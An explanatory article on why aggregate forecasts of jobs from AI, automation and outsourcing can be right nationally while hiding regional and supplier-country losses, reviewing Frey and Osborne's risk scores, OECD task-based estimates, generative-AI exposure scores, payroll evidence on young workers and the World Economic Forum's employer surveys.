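# Why forecasts of total jobs from AI and automation miss regional and national losers

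## How national job totals can rise while some places lose

Forecasts of how automation, artificial intelligence (AI) or foreign trade will change employment usually give one number for a country or the whole world. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, for instance, projected 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million. Such a total can be correct even if a town, a region or an entire country loses a large share of its jobs, because the new jobs may be somewhere else. Predicting which places will lose jobs is a separate problem, and economists have tried several methods, with mixed results.

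Net job creation is the number of jobs created minus the number lost in a given area over a given period. Displacement is the loss of existing jobs or tasks to a machine or a competitor, not counting any new jobs. A call-centre worker whose password-reset calls now go to a chatbot has lost a task. If the company then leaves the team's next three vacancies unfilled, displacement has eliminated three jobs, even though nobody was dismissed.

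The phrase "within a stated area" is also harder to apply to call-centre work, because that work crosses borders. Business process outsourcing (BPO) is customer service, back-office and similar work that a firm buys from an outside provider, often abroad. The client country is where the firms that buy the work and decide whether to automate it are based. When a bank in Ohio pays a provider in Manila to answer its customers, the United States is the client country and the jobs are in the Philippines.

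### The arithmetic

Take an invented country with 10 million jobs in two regions.

| | Jobs at the start | Change | Jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large region | 9,000,000 | +3% (+270,000) | 9,270,000 |
| Small region | 1,000,000 | −10% (−100,000) | 900,000 |
| Whole country | 10,000,000 | +1.7% (+170,000) | 10,170,000 |

The small region has lost 10% of its jobs, even though national employment has risen 1.7%. With the same growth elsewhere, the small region could lose up to 27% of its jobs before the national total stopped growing.

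The example can also include a supplier country, where 400,000 people answer calls for firms in the first country. Those firms install AI agents and cancel half their contracts, so 200,000 jobs disappear. The client country still gains 170,000 jobs, because its total never included the call jobs. Together, the two countries have a net loss of 30,000 jobs, yet a forecast of +1.7% for the client country would be correct. The savings from the cancelled contracts may have paid for some of the new jobs in the large region.

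US data show a similar pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026) reports 7.381 million private-sector job gains and 7.293 million losses between December 2025 and March 2026, a net gain of 88,000. Gains exceeded losses in 29 states but not in the other 21. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports a much larger net gain of 593,000 jobs for the last three months of 2025, yet gains still did not exceed losses in eight states.

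The net change in jobs is also a small difference between two very large numbers, gross job gains and gross job losses. If gross gains in early 2026 had been 1.2% lower, there would have been no net gain. A forecaster who is nearly right about both gains and losses can therefore still be wrong about whether total jobs will rise or fall.

Job gains and losses start to cancel out well below the state level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Technical Note* defines them by the change in headcount at each establishment, usually a single site. A site that drops 50 clerks and hires 50 engineers in the same quarter therefore counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Similarly, a site that sheds workers in spring and hires as many in autumn shows no change over the year. The losses that do appear have many causes, from recessions to bad management, so they don't measure displacement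 by technology.

### Forecasts, scenarios and technical possibility

In public debates about AI and jobs, people often confuse forecasts, scenarios and estimates of technical possibility. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions, which may never occur. An estimate of technical possibility covers what a machine could do, whether or not anyone buys it.

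In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to predict the US labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, at the start of 2030. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The median answer was 61.0% with everything considered, 61.5% if AI progress is slow, and 59.3% if it is rapid. Only the 61.0% is a forecast; the other two figures describe scenarios. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability on average, so a headline built on 59.3% would present an outcome they thought unlikely as the one they expected. If AI progress turns out slow, nobody will be able to check the 59.3%, because it applies only if progress is rapid.

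Exposure is how much of the work in a job, region or country a technology or a rival could affect. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used scores, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023. A task counts as exposed if a tool built on a large language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. An occupation's score depends on how many of its tasks are exposed.

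That procedure leaves out most of what decides whether a job survives. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, lists the missing factors as relative wages, whether firms would profit from automating, how they would rearrange the work, and how much more customers would buy once costs fell. A service that becomes cheaper may sell so much more that it needs more workers than before. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) states that exposure "is neither adoption nor an employment outcome". Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's figure of 47% of US jobs at high risk of computerisation is also an estimate of technical possibility, though readers have often taken it for a forecast of unemployment.

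Exposed work does not always shrink. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) followed nine broad occupational groups across a set of countries and found that employment grew faster in the more exposed groups in both periods it compared. But when a country's index of AI hiring was higher, its more exposed groups did worse relative to the rest. This could be because AI displaced workers, but clerical and cognitive work may also respond to the business cycle differently from other work, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart in such data.

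### How losers drop out of sight

Subtracting job losses from gains hides the losers at the last step of a calculation. In the invented country, whoever calculated the total knew about the 100,000 lost jobs and could easily have shown them by publishing the regional figures next to it. This netting is harder to spot in statistical work that starts from national averages. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* points out that a comparison of whole countries cannot detect losses confined to the exposed occupations within each one.

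Other forecasts miss local losses because their data don't include location. They give each occupation a risk score, which estimates how readily a machine could take over its work, and that score is the same everywhere. Suppose call-centre jobs make up 2% of employment nationally and 15% in one town. If half of those jobs disappear both nationally and in the town, the country loses 1% of its jobs and the town loses 7.5%. To find this difference, forecasters need to combine the risk scores with the number of people in each occupation in each town.

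The problem is worse across borders. Most exposure scores are based on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, but the ILO cautions that workers with the same job title can do quite different tasks in different countries. Lund and colleagues also note that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labour AI systems depend on, although US firms often send that work to poorer countries. A country that does this work and relies on US scores may therefore have no score for some of the jobs it most needs to watch.

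Counting job losses by place requires choosing an area, and the choice affects the results. Workers commute across county lines, so a factory closure in one county can put people out of work in the next. American studies therefore often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* describes how they are built. For each pair of counties, analysts add up the commuters going in both directions and divide by the smaller county's workforce. If 1,500 people commute from a county with 10,000 workers to a bigger neighbour, and 500 come the other way, the tie between the two is 2,000 / 10,000, or 0.2. The analysts join the pair with the strongest tie, treat it as a single unit, and repeat, using the average tie between counties to compare units. They stop when the strongest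 remaining tie falls to about 0.023.

The preliminary 2020 version sorts 3,222 counties into 592 zones. The zones cover all of rural America, while metropolitan and micropolitan areas leave out 61% of counties, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. However, the only justification for the procedure's stopping point is that the result resembles an older map. The procedure also put San Diego in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, roughly nine hours away by car.

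A forecast with good regional data can still miss the losers if it assumes that workers move quickly to new jobs. In many economic models, when demand for labour falls in one region, wages there fall, people leave or change industry, and employment returns to its old level. A forecast based on such a model cannot show lasting unemployment in that region, whatever the data contain. Karger and colleagues observe that in standard frameworks rapid technological change has no long-run effect on employment, and that theory does not settle whether the short-run effect is positive or negative.

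How much this matters depends on how many people move. If all 100,000 workers who lost jobs in the small region find work in the large one, the small region shrinks but none of them stays unemployed. If only 20,000 do, the other 80,000 are out of work in a region with 900,000 jobs, and new entrants to the workforce or immigrants fill the other vacancies in the large region. The best evidence comes from the surge of Chinese imports after 2000. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) reports that manufacturing workers in the hardest-hit American areas became less likely to move away. The assumption that workers will move is even weaker for a supplier country, because a call-centre agent in Manila generally cannot take a job in Ohio without a visa.

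The national job total is the right number for a finance ministry estimating next year's income tax. It is a poor guide for a government deciding whether anyone will need help, or where, because it can rise while some places lose jobs.

### Four tests of a forecast

Most forecasts about jobs make several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong, so it is better to check each claim separately than to ask whether the whole forecast came true. The main claims are about the total number of jobs, the ranking of winners and losers, when the changes will happen, and where.

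A forecast of total jobs should be judged on both the direction and the approximate size of the change. Exact size is too strict a test because the official figures are themselves revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics at one point estimated that US private employment fell by 159,000 in the third quarter of 2025, but three months later it had revised the fall to 115,000.

A forecast's ranking can be tested by checking whether the occupations, industries or regions it marked as losers did worse than the ones it marked as winners. This is the fairest test of an exposure score, because the score doesn't predict total jobs. Rankings from respectable sources can disagree badly. When Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupational groups would grow by 2030, the answers had no relationship to Eloundou's exposure scores. The scores may still be valid measures of exposure, since the economists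 were also considering ageing populations and much else besides AI. But a planner who reads the scores as a list of future job losses is departing from what economists expect.

AI can put occupations at risk at different times in different regions, even when the ranking of occupations by risk is the same everywhere. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) projects that 78.4% of administrative and clerical occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will pass a moderate-risk threshold by 2027, and that regions slower to adopt AI will reach similar levels by 2030. This lag follows from the adoption curve the model assumes for each region and has not yet been observed. But an error of two or three years would be serious for a local government deciding when to pay for retraining.

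Place is the hardest of the four to forecast for outsourced work. A forecaster may correctly rank customer service as the occupation with the heaviest losses and still not know whether a company will cut its contract in Manila or close its last call centre in Ohio. The occupation and technology are the same in both cases, but wages, contracts, politics and the company's plans differ, and occupational scores include none of these.

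Suppose three forecasters had studied the invented country and its supplier. The first predicted growth of 1.7% in every region, which was exactly right for the total but badly wrong for the small region. The second predicted a 5% national fall, with the small region hit hardest. That forecaster got the total badly wrong, but a minister who used only the regional ranking would have sent help to the right place. The third correctly predicted that the supplier country would lose 200,000 jobs, but expected the loss five years too early. A government that acted on that forecast would have spent those years retraining people whose employers were still hiring.

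## Scoring occupations for automation risk

The best-known occupational risk scores come from two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Their 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*, scored 702 US occupations and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of the study by August 2019. Economists have since compared scores of this kind with what happened to employment, and newer scores for generative AI are highest for some quite different occupations.

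### From 70 labels to 47% of US jobs

Frey and Osborne had no record of past automation to learn from, because most of the technology they had in mind was barely in use. They adapted a method from research on offshoring, in which economists had used the O\*NET database to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad. Some of those rankings absurdly put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move, and telephone operators and data-entry clerks among the hardest. Frey and Osborne therefore combined O\*NET's standard measures with human judgement.

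Machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do every task in each job, assuming that enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if the equipment could do them all and a 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations whose labels they felt surest about. Coelli and Borland counted 37 occupations with a 1, including cashiers, file clerks, taxi drivers and accountants, and 33 with a 0, including surgeons, plumbers, waiters and economists.

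To score the other occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET measures of three "bottlenecks", the features that make a job hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of these measures have a scale with examples. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low and performing open-heart surgery is high.

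Each occupation thus becomes a list of nine numbers, x. A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier uses the 70 labelled lists to learn a function f(x), which is higher for occupations that resemble the ones labelled 1. A standard formula then turns it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The probability is 0.5 when f is 0 and about 0.88 when f is 2. The function can be nonlinear, so originality might matter a great deal in jobs that need little dexterity and hardly at all in others. Frey and Osborne applied the trained model to all 702 occupations.

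Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half, over 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the workshop's labels were consistent with the nine measures, but not that the labels were right. They acknowledged that nobody could know whether a label was right until the occupation had been computerised.

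The last step was to add up 2010 employment in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. That gave 47% of jobs at high risk, with 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. An occupation at 0.71 therefore contributed all its workers to the headline figure, and one at 0.69 contributed none. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share with other cut-offs, counting employees only:

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees |
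|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.70 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

No evidence favours 0.7 over 0.9, so the same scores could have produced a headline of 31%.

### What Frey and Osborne claimed

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so their 47% estimate excludes any jobs that new technology might create and does not measure net job creation. They also set aside wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

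Readers who took the 47% for a forecast ignored Frey and Osborne's disclaimers, but the two had given them some encouragement. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon", perhaps within a decade or two. They also predicted two waves of automation with a plateau between them, because few occupations scored in the middle. Coelli and Borland think the plateau is probably an artefact of the method. The model tends to push scores towards 0 and 1, and the workshop had labelled about half of its occupations automatable and half not, so a gap in the middle was likely however the technology developed.

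The scores did not vary by region either. Other researchers soon multiplied them by employment in their own countries and estimated that 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany were at risk. Because each occupation keeps its American score, such estimates differ only because countries have different mixes of occupations.

Frey and Osborne mentioned outsourced work in passing, citing a company whose speech-recognition system reportedly cut costs by 60 to 80% compared with an outsourced call centre. But their total covered only US jobs. The ILO later applied such scores to Philippine call centres.

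### Why scoring tasks gave a smaller share

Giving each occupation a single score treats every bookkeeper as doing the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, scored individual workers instead. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills in which workers report what they do in their jobs. They estimated how the tasks reported by American respondents related to Frey and Osborne's scores, then used that relationship to predict a risk for each worker in 21 countries. A bookkeeper who spends half the week with clients could get a lower score than one who only enters figures.

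The estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to the hard-to-automate tasks that workers in supposedly high-risk occupations still do, such as dealing with people face to face.

Coelli and Borland accept that workers in the same occupation differ, but they doubt that this explains most of the fall from 47% to 9%. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose one group contains two equally large occupations, with scores of 0.95 and 0.25. If the survey's questions about tasks don't distinguish them well, the model will predict something near the average, 0.60, for everyone in the group. Half of these workers were above the 0.7 cut-off before and now none are, although nobody's job has become safer. Much of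 the fall may therefore come from coarser data.

A later OECD estimate by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) partly dealt with this problem. Quintini (2019) explains that they started from Frey and Osborne's work but used the survey's Canadian sample, which has much finer occupation codes. They identified the same occupations in that sample, found survey questions that resembled the bottlenecks, and used the resulting model to predict risk in other countries. Their model drew on 4,656 individual workers, according to GeekWire, while Frey and Osborne's drew on 70 occupations.

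The OECD estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) gives national figures ranging from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in the Slovak Republic. Stijn Broecke notes in a later OECD publication that another third of jobs faced significant change, so the 14% figure leaves out most of the jobs that the OECD expected technology to alter.

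Researchers can use employment data to test whether high-scoring occupations did worse than low-scoring ones. They cannot use it to tell which estimate (47%, 14% or 9%) was correct, because a job that a machine could do may survive for other reasons.

### Did high-risk occupations do worse?

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores against the growth of 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. On its own, the score had some predictive power, as occupations with a score near 0 grew by about 13% over the five years and those near 1 by about 6%. But the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth, and the high-risk group as a whole grew by about 7%.

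Coelli and Borland then tested whether the scores added anything to what economists already knew. Since 2003, labour economists have often sorted occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Routine mental work, here office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other three categories grew by 11 or 12%. Once they accounted for these categories, the gap in growth between the occupations with the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, too small to distinguish from zero. Knowing in 2013 that office and sales work was routine would have been at least as useful to a planner as having all 702 probabilities.

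This failure is more limited than it may sound. The scores overlap heavily with the older categories. Frey and Osborne's scores put 81% of employment in routine mental work at high risk, against 12% in non-routine mental work. They therefore added little to a correct but familiar warning about clerical jobs. Five years is also a short time to test an estimate meant to cover "a decade or two".

Some scores were badly wrong as guides to employment. Personal care aides scored as high risk, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in those five years. The model does not include demand, so it could not have predicted this growth.

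Coelli and Borland also found an inconsistency in the model. Frey and Osborne had argued that dexterity protects jobs from automation, but their risk scores were on average higher in occupations that need more dexterity. Actual employment fitted the argument better than the scores did. Occupations in the bottom third for perception and manipulation grew about 6 percentage points less than those in the middle third, although the top third grew no more than the middle.

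The OECD's task-based scores did better in a similar test. Georgieff and Milanez followed 38 occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and 18% in the safer half. These averages weight small and large occupations equally, so they don't show how many jobs each half gained. Still, the gap of 12 percentage points is large, and the OECD calls its scores good predictors at the occupational level.

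Some occupations were exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs at high risk, but were the second-fastest-growing group. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, among "other clerical support workers", whose estimated risk was only a little above average. Customer services clerks, the group closest to call-centre work, had below-average risk but grew more slowly than average.

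The scores did not help predict which countries would lose jobs. Total employment grew in all 21, from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland, and it did not grow more slowly in higher-risk countries. In its abstract, the OECD reports that employment grew faster in those countries, but the text of the brief supports only the weaker claim. One possible explanation is that automation raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand. Productivity did tend to grow faster in higher-risk countries, but the OECD treats this only as suggestive evidence.

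The risk scores could rank occupations fairly well, but they were almost no use to a government for predicting national employment. They were also a poor guide to who would end up out of work. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of the highly educated. Yet over the seven years studied, the employment rate of the less educated kept pace with that of other groups, largely because there were fewer less educated workers each year.

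### Scores for generative AI

About ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne argued in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal* that generative AI had weakened the creative and social bottlenecks they had identified, particularly for work done at a distance. Face-to-face work, they argued, remained hard to automate. By this reasoning, call centre jobs are now more exposed to automation, because the work is social but almost never face to face.

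The newer exposure scores also rank occupations differently. Frey and Osborne put most production and transport jobs in the high-risk group and found that risk fell as wages and education rose. In the 2023 scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, the least exposed fifth of occupations consists largely of manual labour, cleaning and care work, and the most exposed fifth includes software development.

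The reversal is only partial. Frey and Osborne already rated most office and administrative support jobs as high-risk, and bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are also fairly exposed on the new scores. The position of professional and manual work relative to clerical work is mainly what changed. This is partly because Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could replace an entire occupation, whereas the newer scores measure time saved on separate tasks. General pediatricians' exposure of 48% therefore does not mean that hospitals could manage with half as many.

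To score an occupation's exposure to AI, human raters and the language model GPT-4 sorted its tasks into classes. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, ½ if that saving would need additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 if AI could not halve the time. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that the ½ was chosen, not measured. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three score 1, four score ½ and three score 0, its exposure is (3 × 1 + 4 × ½) / 10, or 50%. It would be 30% if the tasks that need software that doesn't exist yet got no credit, and 70% if they got full credit.

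Mouchel and colleagues built their own index to see how much this matters. They had seven openly available AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, then adjusted the results to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. Their index gave fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores with the weight of ½, but more when they counted only what a chatbot can do alone. Any single count of "exposed workers" therefore depends on an assumption about future software, which the people who publish the count usually don't state.

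Comparing the scores with actual use is a sensible but limited check. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match showed any measured use of Claude, and a zero may just mean that workers use another product. The usage measure also gives a zero to any task that the 2023 scores rated as unexposed, so it is not a fully independent test of those scores.

Exposure scores also depend on which AI model assigns them. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. They agreed more on purely physical or purely linguistic work, so the exposure of a job that consists of answering written queries is probably less uncertain than the team leader's.

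Evidence that the scores predict employment is mixed. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues compared ten years' worth of exposure measures and found that they correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with each other. No single measure predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of several explained 29.8% of the variation, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. That is a substantial improvement, but a combination weighted towards the measures that were most informative in past data may predict less well on new data.

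### Young workers in US payroll data

The most detailed test so far, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a payroll processor for US employers. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by their 2023 exposure scores and compares employment growth across these groups after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

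Among workers of all ages, exposure made little difference. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as a 19% gap, because employment in the exposed occupations was at 89% of its starting level instead of the 110% it would have reached had it kept pace with the others (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

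Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a gap this large hardly affects the total. The gap is also easy to miss in figures for all young workers, whose employment fell by only 2% because less exposed occupations were hiring.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left jobs in exposed occupations fell, so a count of layoffs would have missed almost all of the change. SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, reports the same pattern in customer service, where employment of older workers was stable or growing while employment of young workers fell.

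How people use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations in which Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks with occupations in which they mostly work alongside it. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, young workers' employment grew about 10% less. After accounting for the type of use, the researchers found no clear relationship between the amount of use and young workers' employment.

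Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer jobs, or adjust for remote work and exposure to interest rates, and five other exposure measures give similar results. But in a slightly different comparison, between the most and least exposed fifths, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 to 9 percentage points. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

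Exposed occupations had also been declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT, after a boom early in the pandemic. By November 2022 they were back to about where they had been before the boom, so its end cannot easily explain why they kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

A bigger worry is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the payroll records, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. For now, the 19% figure is better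 evidence about white-collar firms than about the whole US economy.

The payroll data also show regional differences that occupational scores leave out. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped states by how much their workforces use Claude, and found the sharpest falls where use was highest. The states differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that adoption caused the falls, but a forecaster could not have predicted from exposure scores alone that young workers in the West would fare worst.

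## Asking employers and experts to predict job totals

Occupational scores leave out employers' budgets, contracts and hiring plans, so another approach is to ask employers what they intend to do. The World Economic Forum set up a survey for this purpose in 2015 and has published five *Future of Jobs* reports. Employers know about their own companies, but the Forum uses their answers to estimate jobs across much of the world.

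### From 1,043 companies to 78 million jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* uses 1,043 responses to a questionnaire that chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy answered between May and September 2024. Their companies employ more than 14.1 million people. Business schools, employers' associations and other partners distributed the questionnaire, targeting the largest companies in each economy, with a threshold of 500 employees. The respondents are therefore not a random sample, even of large firms.

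Respondents could name up to five roles in each of four groups: main roles that would grow by 2030, main roles that would shrink, main roles that would stay the same size, and small but strategically important roles that would grow. They then estimated each group's share of their workforce and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change. A company could therefore name ten growing roles but only five shrinking ones. This may tilt the results towards growth, though it is hard to tell by how much.

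The Forum then combines the answers for each role. In simplified form:

net growth = (employers expecting growth × their average growth − employers expecting decline × their average decline) / all employers naming the role

Suppose 100 employers name a role. Fifty expect it to grow by 20%, 20 expect it to shrink by 25%, and 30 expect no change. Net growth is (50 × 20% − 20 × 25%) / 100, or 5%. If 40 million people do this work worldwide, the forecast is 2 million extra jobs.

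The Forum bases its estimates of the number of people in each role on ILO data. These data cover broad occupational categories, so the Forum has to approximate the numbers for narrower roles. The category that contains call-centre agents, for example, includes bank tellers and receptionists. The data also don't include China, so the Forum assumes that China has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world. Adding China raises the total from 2.18 billion employees to 2.76 billion.

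The survey produced enough answers only for roles held by 1.18 billion of these 2.76 billion employees. The World Economic Forum describes the net gain of 78 million as 7% of "today's total employment", but it is 7% of the 1.18 billion and less than 3% of the 2.76 billion. The forecast doesn't cover the other 1.58 billion employees. If 5% of their jobs disappeared, the loss of 79 million would cancel the net gain. The Forum warns readers not to treat its figures as comprehensive, but it concludes that the global outlook is "strongly net-positive".

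The Forum expects 35 million more farmworkers by 2030, equal to 45% of the net gain in jobs. It expects this growth, from a base of more than 200 million, mainly because of efforts to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The Forum's survey does not cover small enterprises or informal work, and relatively few of the world's farmworkers have an employer with 500 staff, so the farmworker figure is probably the weakest part of the total.

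### How much of the total is about AI

The 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones cover every trend in the survey, including ageing populations, climate policy and the cost of living. AI and information processing account for 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the losses, a net gain of 2 million. Robots and autonomous systems account for a net loss of 5 million. Press coverage can confuse the survey's totals with the effects of AI. eWeek's *170 Million New Jobs, 92 Million Lost*, for instance, put the totals under a headline about an "AI Employment Paradox".

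The Forum's AI figures are more useful for comparing AI with other trends than for calculating its share of the total. The net figures for individual trends add up to only about 34 million, less than half of the net total of 78 million, so dividing 9 million by 92 million does not show that AI causes a tenth of the losses.

Executives were more pessimistic when asked a simpler question in a separate 2024 survey. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) reports that, of more than 10,000 executives surveyed, 54% expected AI to displace a large number of existing jobs and only 24% expected it to create a large number. These are shares of executives, not of jobs, so they don't strictly contradict the small net gain from the *Future of Jobs* survey, but on their own they give little reason to expect it.

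### Five editions and three changes of sign

| Edition | Jobs created | Jobs lost | Net | Period | Economies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.0 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million | 2015–2020 | 15 |
| 2018 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million | 2018–2022 | 20 |
| 2020 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million | 2020–2025 | 26 |
| 2023 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million | 2023–2027 | 45 |
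| 2025 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million | 2025–2030 | 55 |

The 2016 and 2025 rows follow the Forum's own text. The other three give the headline totals as commentators usually quote them.

Some of the swings may reflect real changes in what employers expected. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, graphic designers went from a moderately growing occupation to one just outside the ten fastest-declining, which the World Economic Forum thinks may be due to generative AI. But the coverage also changed. *The Future of Jobs* (2016) used answers from 371 employers, about a third as many as in 2025. A rise in the forecast from −14 million to +78 million therefore doesn't show that the outlook improved for any particular group of workers.

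The 2016 figures also leave out some losses. The Forum published a net change for each of 12 job families. The six shrinking families lose about 7.2 million jobs in total and the six growing ones gain about 2.0 million, which almost exactly match the headline "total loss" and "total gain". Both headline figures therefore appear to be sums of net changes. If employers had planned to cut 500,000 management jobs and add 900,000 other management jobs, the "total loss" of 7.1 million would not have included the cuts.

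The Forum followed up in January 2026 with *Four Futures*, a set of scenarios without new job totals. The scenarios combine fast or slow AI progress with a well-prepared or poorly prepared workforce, and indicate whether unemployment, productivity and other measures would rise or fall in each case. In the scenario with slow progress and a poorly prepared workforce, the gains go mainly to businesses and places with AI expertise, while others become less competitive. This describes regional losers, but a government can't use it to determine whether its own region is one of them. The Forum still cited the 2025 projection in both *Four Futures* and *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026).

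### Can anyone check the expired forecasts?

The 2016, 2018 and 2020 editions cover periods that are now over, but nobody can simply mark their forecasts right or wrong. The Forum tries to count only "structural" gains and losses, and no statistical agency separates these from the rest. The 2016 edition predicted 7.1 million lost jobs over five years in economies with 65% of the world's workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts all losses, recorded more than that at private employers in the United States alone in the first three months of 2026.

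The net figure is easier to compare with official data, which show whether total employment rose or fell. But a net loss of 5.1 million is well under 1% of the workforce in those economies, so errors in counting employment in China or India could easily be larger. The pandemic also arrived in the forecast's final year. If employment was lower at the end of 2020 than in 2015, the forecast would look correct for a reason unrelated to the trends in the survey. The sample changes with each edition too, so it is difficult to compare what the same employers predicted with what they later did.

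The rankings are easier to test, and their record is mixed. Office and administrative work accounted for two-thirds of the job losses predicted in 2016. That prediction looks good, at least for the United States, where Coelli and Borland's data show office and sales jobs growing far more slowly than other work. The industry ranking looks worse. According to the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), employers expected healthcare to lose the most jobs. Yet the number of personal care aides in the United States nearly doubled in the five years to 2018, and by 2025 the Forum was predicting significant growth in care jobs.

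In the 2016 edition, employers expected net job gains in only five of the 15 economies: the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN (counted as one economy), Mexico, the United Kingdom, the United States and Turkey. They expected net losses in the other ten, including Germany and Japan, where employment rose between 2015 and 2019. This is evidence against the forecast, but it is not conclusive, because employment can grow for reasons the survey did not cover.

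### What the country results leave out

ASEAN had the best outlook in 2016, with 3.72 jobs expected to be gained for every job lost. But that ratio covers ten countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, so it could have hidden heavy losses in Philippine call centres.

The 2025 edition profiles 55 economies, including India and the Philippines. Each profile describes what companies operating in that country expect, mostly as the share of respondents who gave a particular answer. However, the Forum lets each company associate itself with up to ten economies, and more than half operate in more than one. Suppose an American bank has 8,000 staff in Ohio and 2,000 in Manila, and expects customer service to shrink because it plans to close the Manila office. Its answers would count towards both the American and the Philippine results, although all the losses would be in the Philippines.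 The regional results group companies by the location of their headquarters, so the bank would count only as North American in those results.
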